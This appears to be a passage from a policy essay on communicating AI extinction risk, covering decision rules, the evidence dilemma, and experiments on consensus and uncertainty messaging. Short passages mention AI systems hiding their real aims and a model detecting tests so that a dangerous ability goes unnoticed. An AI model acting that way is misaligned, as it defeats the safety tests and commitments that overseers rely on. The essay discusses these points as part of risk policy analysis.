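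Measures with small effects are even more sensitive to this. If the research programme adds only a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, perhaps because some of its discoveries also make AI more capable, its break-even probability rises from 0.13% to about 1.1%, and the person who puts the risk at 0.4% would again not support it. A cheap measure is easy to agree on only if people also agree that it is nearly harmless. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the more general point that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

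### Rules for a range of probabilities

A government whose four experts put the probability at 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 25% could also stop looking for the right figure and adopt a decision rule that uses the whole range. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules. The table applies five of them to the two measures in the original example, leaving out any added risks.

| Rule | Research | Halt |
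|---|---|---|
| Act only if every estimate favours it | No | No |
| Use the ordinary average (7.6%) | Yes | Yes |
| Use the geometric mean (0.84%) | Yes | No |
| Choose whatever does best at the most pessimistic estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Yes | Yes |

One expert's 25% estimate accounts for most of the ordinary average. Without it, the average would be 1.8%, and the halt would narrowly fail. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four estimates, gives less weight to extremely high estimates and more to very low ones.

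The regret rule compares the cost of each possible mistake. If the government halts AI and the true figure is 0.01%, it has wasted nearly $50 trillion. If it doesn't and the true figure is 25%, it has missed a net benefit of $550 trillion. The second mistake is far bigger, so the rule favours the halt.

These rules are most useful for the research programme, which passes four of the five and fails the first only because of the expert whose estimate is 0.01%. For the halt, choosing a rule is about as contentious as choosing a probability. People who want a halt will prefer worst-case rules, and people who don't will prefer unanimity, which in practice gives the least worried expert a veto. Worst-case rules can also reject precautions. If one expert says that a halt carries a 10% chance of an equally large disaster, the pessimistic rule rejects the halt.

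Jones instead lets the risk vary evenly between 0% and 2%, varies the other inputs too, and runs the model 10 million times. In a third of the runs the best amount to spend is nothing, although the average is 8.1% of GDP a year. When he lets the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs with no spending falls to 13%. His way of counting costs makes the averages too high, but the runs with no spending are still informative because they come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, and the shared claims don't rule out either.

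### The evidence dilemma

Ministers usually can't wait for experts to settle on p, r or q. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called their position an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. On loss of control, it warned that if AI progresses very fast and systems commonly hide their real aims, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time for the technical work.

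In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues again describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may act too early on weak evidence or wait too long for better evidence. They add that measures taken too early can become entrenched. Almost every expert could accept that this dilemma exists, so it is a good example of a shared claim. But accepting it doesn't settle which mistake is more likely or more harmful, so a minister who does could still either ban a model or do nothing.

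Some people on each side think the answer is obvious. On one side, some industry figures want governments to hold off until there is compelling evidence of harm. Irving (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay whose headline ends "Until It's Too Late". Someone who shares his estimate of about 50% has little need for more evidence, since that is more than 20 times the break-even probability even for the halt in the example.

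Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by adopting measures that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. Requiring companies to register their models and report on risks costs little, and would be useful even if the risk turns out to be small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later policy needs. Some people who want high standards of proof apply them mainly to policies that commit governments heavily, so they might not object to rules like these.

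DeepMind recommends acting now on severe harms that are already foreseeable and deferring other risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. By then, the worry may have proved unfounded or a remedy may be easier to design. This approach relies on researchers seeing the deferred risks coming in time, and DeepMind expects that they will as long as safety research speeds up too.

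A conditional commitment can get sceptics to accept a costly measure as well. In an "if-then" commitment, as the 2026 report calls it, a company or government decides now what it will do if tests find a particular dangerous ability. The person who puts the risk at 0.4% and the person who puts it at 25% can both promise to stop development at that point, because the first doubts that tests will ever find the ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, though most such efforts are voluntary.

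The test is the weak point because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in a model that can detect when it is being tested. The worried signatory would then have given up the chance to argue for an immediate halt in return for a promise that never takes effect.

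## How audiences respond to agreement, figures and stated uncertainty

Governments rarely adopt costly precautions that voters don't want, so people who warn about AI need to know how audiences respond. No published experiment appears to have compared responses to a claim that experts agree on with responses to a probability figure. Researchers have tested other warnings about AI and have run much larger experiments on similar messages about climate change and official statistics.

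### Warnings about AI

The closest evidence to a direct comparison is an informal 2024 poll by AI Impacts, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. AI Impacts questioned about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI is to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then answered the question again. One of the arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

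In the main round, 65% of participants kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The argument from expert opinion did worst. In the version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument is that the median members of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters often put "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. That wording mixes the two kinds of message by reporting what experts have in common and also giving figures.

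A commenter on the results had a plausible explanation. The participants' median estimate before they read anything was already 11%, so someone who learned that experts say 5% or less had a reason to come down. If that is right, the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers could reassure much of the public. (The commenter also doubted that the typical person really expects a one in nine chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if they did.)

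The poll is weak evidence, since only about 45 people read each argument in the main round and participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. Still, when the first round paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Campaigners who add the sceptics' reasons to a warning should probably expect it to be much less persuasive, though honesty may justify that.

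In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The July script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this appeal to authority fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

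For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious found the story much more persuasive than the executives, and thinks it made future dangers seem real to people who had considered them conjecture. But Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed the script in other ways between rounds, for instance by acknowledging in August that the risks sound like science fiction. The executives are also a poor stand-in for expert agreement, since they run companies that sell the technology.

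In the July dial tests, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, a more encouraging result for people who want action without agreement about doom. The list Engagious recommends after both rounds includes government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but more willing to accept specific measures. None of the six policies would stop AI development, so the tests don't show whether people who don't fear a catastrophe would accept a halt.

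Advocates who want to build a public movement have also compared message themes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. On jobs and children, descriptions of tangible risks did better than appeals to consensus.

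This method makes people choose between messages, so it measures which ones they prefer but not how much any message changes their minds. A warning about extinction could come last in every set and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues ran the survey in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face hack. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low, and that searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after the death of a 16-year-old made the news. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 makes it harder to argue that the public ignores extinction.

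### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Seth Lazar, Arvind Narayanan and others worried in 2023 that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none.

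The headlines about existential risks strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants in every group considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

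This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but a rating scale lets people be very concerned about everything at once. An editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose, and Lazar and colleagues were writing about global priorities, which involve the same kind of choice. Nobody measured what happened to newspaper space or public money.

### A reading session and a book talk

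*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, with verbs like "think" and "decide", changes how people think about it. The 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading a text, and the choice of language made little or no difference.

Hou and colleagues added a "Doomsday" condition to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. In it, 97 people read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including a warning that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they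 did not, were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second.

The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising given how alarming the texts were, although an experiment with 97 readers could easily have missed a modest change. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions before and after reading, on both loss of control and safety testing, so the different questions could explain some of the drop in confidence in testing. If the drop is real, it suggests that the public can take in a claim about the limits of testing, which is also one of the claims experts can most easily agree on. The experts in Field's survey, who read a single short text, barely changed their views.

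A live event produced larger changes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

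| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as the estimate. The median answer moved up one range, which counts as 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points. 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

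Agreement on priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or two more people out of 89, but it was already too high to rise much. Eleven more people strongly agreed, which suggests that the event affected participants' sense of priority as well as their estimates.

The poll taken before the talk may be more useful than the change between polls. Of the 89 people polled, 43% put the probability below 40% and 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so at least a third held both views. Supporters of shared claims would predict this, but an estimate of 30% is still very high, and the poll asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

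People who had read or heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of those 15, nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade because they haven't heard the objections, but ten experts are far too few to establish this.

Given the book's title, the audience was almost certainly self-selected, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give higher answers just after hearing Soares, although the poll was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study.

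The wider public is less united on the same statement about priority. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed in an earlier poll by the research organisation. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Campaigners can't answer that objection by adding signatories, because it is about how AI compares with other problems.

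### Telling people that experts agree

Climate researchers have studied consensus messages, which tell people how many experts agree on something, for more than a decade. Their best-known message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, describes agreement about a fact. A message that AI risk is serious is closer to another climate message, that 88% of the surveyed scientists who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change consider climate change a crisis.

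*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read the 97% message alone, both messages together, or an unrelated control text. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers.

| What participants were asked about | 97% message, compared with control | Both messages, compared with control |
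|---|---|---|
| How many scientists agree that humans cause climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Whether climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Whether humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Whether it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| How worried they are | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Whether they support public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average person who read the message gave a higher estimate of scientists' agreement than about 68% of the control group (d = 0.47). The average reader was also more worried than about 52% of the control group (d = 0.05), where 50% would mean no effect. The message therefore corrected people's beliefs about scientists, slightly changed their beliefs about the climate, and had almost no effect on their support for action.

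People who also read that 88% call it a crisis were no more worried, no more inclined to see a crisis and no more supportive of action than people who read the 97% message alone. The added sentence did raise their estimate of how many scientists see a crisis (d = 0.23 compared with the control group).

Većkalov and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants had already guessed that about 84% of scientists consider climate change a crisis, so they had little to learn. And 88% may not sound like enough agreement, because other studies have found that even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message.

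In the experiment described in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers randomly assigned people to read about high agreement among climate scientists (97%) or low agreement (63%), and gave others similar messages about genetically modified food. Beliefs shifted along with perceived agreement. This is discouraging for anyone with a similar message about AI, because the best figure available is the 70% of surveyed researchers who wanted more priority for safety research in 2023, which is much closer to the experiment's low level than to its high one.

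Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that numerical statements about climate scientists led people to give higher estimates of agreement than statements without a number. But almost all climate scientists agree, so the number was high. A figure of 70% could easily lower the estimate of a reader who would otherwise have taken "most" to mean nine in ten, so a campaigner might be tempted to leave it out and write "most researchers".

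One-off messages may do more indirectly. According to the gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree change their own attitudes, which then increases their support for action. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, supports this sequence. This finding is compatible with the null result in the 27 countries if the effect shrinks at each step, so that a large change in what people think scientists believe produces only a tiny change in their support for government action.

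Većkalov and colleagues relied on volunteers, 68% of whom had degrees, so their samples don't represent the 27 populations. Their results still suggest that consensus messages need not polarise people. The messages corrected misperceptions most among people who trusted climate scientists less and people on the right, mainly because those people had started out underestimating the agreement more. Engagious found the opposite with warnings from AI executives, which worked on liberals but not conservatives. A percentage from a survey of researchers might work better than three famous names, but nobody has tested one in the same groups.

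Supporters of AI can use consensus messages too. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement on socially beneficial AI increased support for AI research. The effect was indirect. The messages led people to think more scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these increased their support. Voters could therefore hear two true consensus messages, one about AI's benefits and one about the need for safety research, that have opposite effects on their feelings.

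### Admitting uncertainty

Many people worry that giving a range around a probability figure will make them look uninformed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read the estimate with a caveat that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Across the four online experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal caveats reduced it by 0.55. Verbal caveats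 also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number (by 0.21), while ranges made no clear difference (0.03).

The results held for migration, a more divisive subject, regardless of people's existing views on it. On the BBC's site, 1,531 readers took part in a study after seeing one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

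Everyone in these experiments saw a number, and the verbal caveat made it look less reliable without indicating by how much. The results therefore don't show that words damage trust and numbers don't. They matter mainly to people who publish figures, because the shared claim that AI risk is serious contains no probability to undermine. "About 5%, though this is very uncertain" will probably reduce trust more than "5%, with most answers between 1% and 20%" (if the data support such a range).

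AI estimates also differ from unemployment statistics in ways that probably make ranges reduce trust more. The range for unemployment was about 5% either side of the estimate. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, which some readers would reasonably take to mean that nobody knows. Unemployment is also a fact about the present, which statisticians could in principle count. A forecast of COVID-19 deaths is closer to an AI forecast, and *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that people who saw such a forecast as a range had less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

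Listeners also differ in how they judge a speaker who gives a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

In a 2020 review of experiments, the communication researchers Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that such mixed results varied with the type of uncertainty. Disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while margins of error and probabilities more often had neutral or positive ones.

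The psychologist Michael Smithson had earlier found that people dislike conflict between experts more than they dislike vagueness. If two witnesses both say that a car was either blue or green, a listener who trusts them equally learns about as much as if one had said blue and the other green. But people tend to prefer the witnesses who agree, and to think less of witnesses who contradict each other.

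Estimates of AI risk involve both ranges and conflicts between experts. Geoffrey Hinton's "10% to 20%" is a range from one person, and listeners would probably accept it as they accept a margin of error. But his estimate conflicts with that of Yann LeCun, with whom he shared a Turing Award. If Smithson's result applies, listeners will respond better to hearing both men say that more safety research is worthwhile than to hearing their conflicting estimates, even if the estimates are more informative.

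### What to expect from each message

Telling people that experts share a claim will probably teach them something about experts but change little else. Climate scientists' agreement is stronger than any among AI researchers, yet reporting it raised worry by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The claim about safety research may have even less effect, since most Americans already agree that AI risk should be a priority. Research on verbal probabilities suggests that people will differ widely in how they interpret "could" and "cannot be ruled out", so an average effect near zero could also mean that some listeners became more worried and others less.

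The effect of a figure is less predictable, because it depends on what the listener already believes. The AI Impacts poll suggests that 5% may lower the estimates of people who would have said 11%. Someone who has never considered the possibility could find the same 5% alarming, just as Evan Hubinger's 10% alarmed many people in September. What accompanies the figure probably matters too. Hubinger added that there was no plan, while the people in the poll read a summary of what groups of experts think.

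Tests of AI messages offer some support for a third approach, leading with an incident that people can picture. Engagious got its best results that way, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that concrete harms did better than distant ones. Neither result comes from a randomised comparison with a shared claim or a figure.

An experiment to settle the matter would randomly assign people to read a shared claim, a probability figure, a plain argument with no mention of experts, or an unrelated text. It would then ask what they believe, how far they trust the speaker, and whether they support specific measures, including some expensive ones, both immediately and a few weeks later. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on climate worry (0.05) would require about 6,300 people per group, or 25,000 in total. Detecting an effect on trust as large as that of the verbal caveats (0.55)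 would require only about 50 people per group, so a small study could at least show whether the shared claim or the probability figure badly damages trust in the speaker.

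## Whether leading with agreement hides the disagreement

A minister who reads that 70% of surveyed AI researchers want safety research to get more priority might conclude that 70% of them expect a catastrophe without it. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the statistic is true. Critics of shared claims worry about this kind of mistake, however persuasive the claims are. If a message wins support because people overestimate how much experts agree, its success makes the problem worse.

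### What committees leave out

In the mid-1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a committee of scientists to assess the dangers of radiation, including how large a dose the public could accept. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty studied how the members weighed reaching a consensus against accurately reporting how much they disagreed.

The committee members disagreed about whether to put a number on the harm. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, the geneticist Hermann Muller wanted to add up the damage from every mutation, far into the future, as a loss of Darwinian fitness (success in surviving and reproducing). Many members thought this simplified human welfare so much that it was misleading. Muller saw the problem but knew of no other way to estimate the total. The committee's 1956 report included his argument without relying on it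 exclusively, so both he and Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist who disagreed with him, could sign it. People who argue about p(doom) today have a similar dispute about whether a rough figure for an unmeasurable harm is better than none.

Beatty describes committee members as "jointly accepting" a position, meaning they let it stand as the group's view whatever each of them privately thinks. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two motives he considers for hiding disagreement. One is the paternalistic belief that the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents settle their differences in private. The other is to protect the experts' standing, since people who see experts dispute each other's knowledge may wonder whether any of them knows enough. Beatty adds that experts with a good record on public questions can point to that record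 instead, so those without one have more reason to play down their disagreements.

Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so people who warn about AI have a strong motive to hide their disagreements. But they are unlikely to succeed, because Hinton and LeCun argue in public. Overcoming Bias asks whether the public can infer that experts who hide their disagreements know less than they pretend. Listeners who discover the disagreement may well draw that conclusion.

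The International AI Safety Report avoids hiding the disagreement by stating that opinion on loss of control varies greatly. The disagreement is more likely to be lost later, when a speechwriter quotes only the worrying half of the sentence.

### Consensus reports and the worst case

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether seeking consensus makes their reports too mild. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out the possibility that ice would flow off Greenland and West Antarctica much faster, because the available models couldn't simulate it.

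Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers needed to hear about "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay". Michael Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*. Judging by the excerpts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, his group was most bothered that the IPCC had published a narrower range for sea-level rise than in its previous assessment, with a lower upper end, just after new observations had revealed how little the models captured. The summary for policymakers didn't mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The full chapters explained these limits, but the summaries that people actually read often left the caveats out or made them cryptic.

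Others rejected this account. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) describes a letter that accused Oppenheimer's group of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Several of the IPCC report's authors also said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

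Those interviews appear in *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 study by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues. It compared the IPCC's projections with what happened and found several underestimates and few overestimates. For example, the 2001 assessment projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. Temperature projections were more accurate, and the IPCC's first assessment projected too much warming.

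Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to scientists "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Critics reinforce the habit. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A mild late winter prevented it, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals, though they have only a few cases and acknowledge other possible explanations.

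The comparison with AI is imperfect because people can also benefit from making frightening forecasts. But a claim that every signatory accepts, including the least worried, will leave out the worst possibilities even if no one is being timid.

The sea-level case also shows the risk of relying on figures. The IPCC's numerical range looked more certain than the science behind it, and readers remembered the numbers. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. That phrase is vague, but it is useful next to a range because it lets readers know that the range doesn't cover everything. Oppenheimer's group also suggested replacing some of the big consensus reports with shorter ones, perhaps by competing teams. Worried and sceptical AI researchers could do the same, so they wouldn't have to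 agree on wording.

### The motte and the bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel used the name "motte and bailey" for doctrines whose supporters want to believe something bold but retreat to something safe when anyone objects. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. Its motte was a mound with a stone tower that was easy to defend but dark and damp, and its bailey was the surrounding land, which was pleasant but hard to defend. The owners lived in the bailey and retreated to the motte only when attacked. Shackel later wrote on the blog Practical Ethics that the crudest way to exploit such a doctrine is to argue "Motte, therefore Bailey", inferring the bold claim from the safe one.

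In a debate about AI, the motte could be "loss of control cannot be ruled out" and the bailey "a catastrophe is likely enough to justify halting AI development". Suppose a campaigner tells a parliamentary committee that experts agree on the first claim and that the government should therefore order a halt. An MP objects that many experts think a catastrophe very unlikely. The campaigner answers that nobody said it was likely, only that it can't be ruled out, and the MP has no reply. The next morning the campaigner repeats the call for a halt on the radio because "the experts agree". The first claim is true even if the risk is one in ten million, but the illustrative $50 trillion halt was worth its cost only if the risk was above about 2%. The campaigner therefore needs a separate argument that the risk is that high.

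The phrase "cannot be ruled out" makes it easy to shift between an alarming reading and a literal one. It fits what Shackel calls a "Troll's Truism", an ambiguous statement in which an exciting falsehood gains plausibility from a trivial truth. Sceptics have their own truism, that nobody knows the probability. This is easy to defend, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to worry about.

Critics should be careful about whom they accuse of a motte-and-bailey. Shackel thinks that people who declare their adherence to one doctrine can fairly be criticised together, even if some defend the motte while others advance the bailey. But a mathematician who joins a safety panel and an activist who wants to ban superintelligence may both worry about AI without sharing a doctrine. Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit the charge either, because they defend the bold claim openly and consider the mild one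 inadequate.

One way to test the charge is to ask whether the speaker would be satisfied if everyone accepted the weak claim and did only what follows from it. A speaker who wants more money for safety research might be, but one who wants a halt would not, and should say at the start that they want a halt. The Center for AI Safety's overstated 2023 headline exposed the Center to the charge but doesn't prove it, because nobody has shown that the Center used the statement's milder text to fend off objections to the headline.

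### Misleading people with true statements

Psychologists call the active use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bill Clinton's 1998 statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made the statement true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

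In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer emailed to ask whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could either tell the truth or lie that it had never had any. The other half could either tell the truth or palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before in freezing weather. Of those who could palter, 71% misled the buyer, compared with 55% of those who could lie, even though lying gave an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and paltering only 60%. Participants also rated paltering as much more ethical than lying, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

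In the other experiments, palterers thought their behaviour more moral than their counterparts did, and those who were found out damaged their reputations about as much as liars did. Participants also judged a palter less ethical when it answered a direct question than when the speaker had volunteered it.

One co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who collected which data, three of the other four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

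When a listener asks directly how likely the danger is, an expert who puts it at 1% and replies that no serious scientist rules it out is paltering if the aim is to make the listener think the probability is higher. An expert who privately believes 50% and answers that the median researcher says 5% is reporting accurately but hiding what the listener probably wanted to know. The experiments on paltering studied people trying to sell something, and nobody has repeated them with warnings about AI. Listeners might forgive a scientist who was trying to protect them, or they might expect more honesty from a scientist than from a car seller.

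### When leaving things out is fair

Defenders of shared claims can reply that every message leaves something out. A falling-rocks sign gives no probability, and nobody accuses the highway authority of hiding a dispute among geologists. The sign tells drivers enough to slow down. Someone deciding whether to buy a house under the cliff needs to know more, and a seller who presented the sign as a full account of the danger would be misleading the buyer.

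On this view, a shared claim misleads only if the speaker withholds its limits or conceals their own view when someone asks. An official can decline to give a personal estimate without breaking this rule if they do so openly and describe what other experts think. They would break it by answering a question about probability with only a statement about agreement.

This is a good defence, but publishing the limits somewhere isn't always enough. People who read only Chivers's news item never saw Christiano's footnote, and few ministers read the chapters containing the IPCC's caveats. Most of the public will also never get to question the speaker. A speaker who can predict that people will take "experts agree" to mean that experts agree on the size of the risk should prevent that mistake, preferably in the same sentence.

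### Why experts differ, in one sentence

Telling people that experts disagree leaves them wondering why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

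The team then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including pairs from guests who had never met. The models classified 82% of the pairs as real contradictions and searched each pair for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values.

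For LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are about as far apart as possible, the models found that both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun expects defensive AI systems to counter hostile ones, as spam filters counter spam. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. (They also disagree about whether past technologies, for which countermeasures always appeared, are a useful guide.)

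That disagreement fits into one sentence, but two people can't stand for a whole field. Among the optimistic guests, the most common argument was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, so the sentence should also mention speed:

Experts differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and whether safety measures could keep up or people could recover from a serious failure.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of AI experts, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them in private. Two human reviewers checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but that doesn't show that the models' later judgements about where arguments clash were right. The result is more credible because the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, which used a different method, also traced the disagreement to forecasts and ideas about how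 the world works.

### Three drafts and one question

Suppose a science adviser has to write a short statement for a minister. The adviser's claim draft contains only things that most experts accept:

Nobody can yet show by testing that an advanced AI system is safe. In a large 2023 survey, 70% of the AI researchers who answered wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

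The figure draft contains only a number:

The median answer in a large 2023 survey was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad.

The combined draft adds the range of opinion and the reason for it:

Nobody can yet show by testing that an advanced AI system is safe. In a large 2023 survey, 70% of the AI researchers who responded wanted research on reducing AI's risks to get more priority. They disagreed widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer was 5%, but at least one in twenty said zero and about one in twenty said 70% or more. Experts differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, whether safety measures could keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

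The minister reads one of these and asks, "So how likely is it?"

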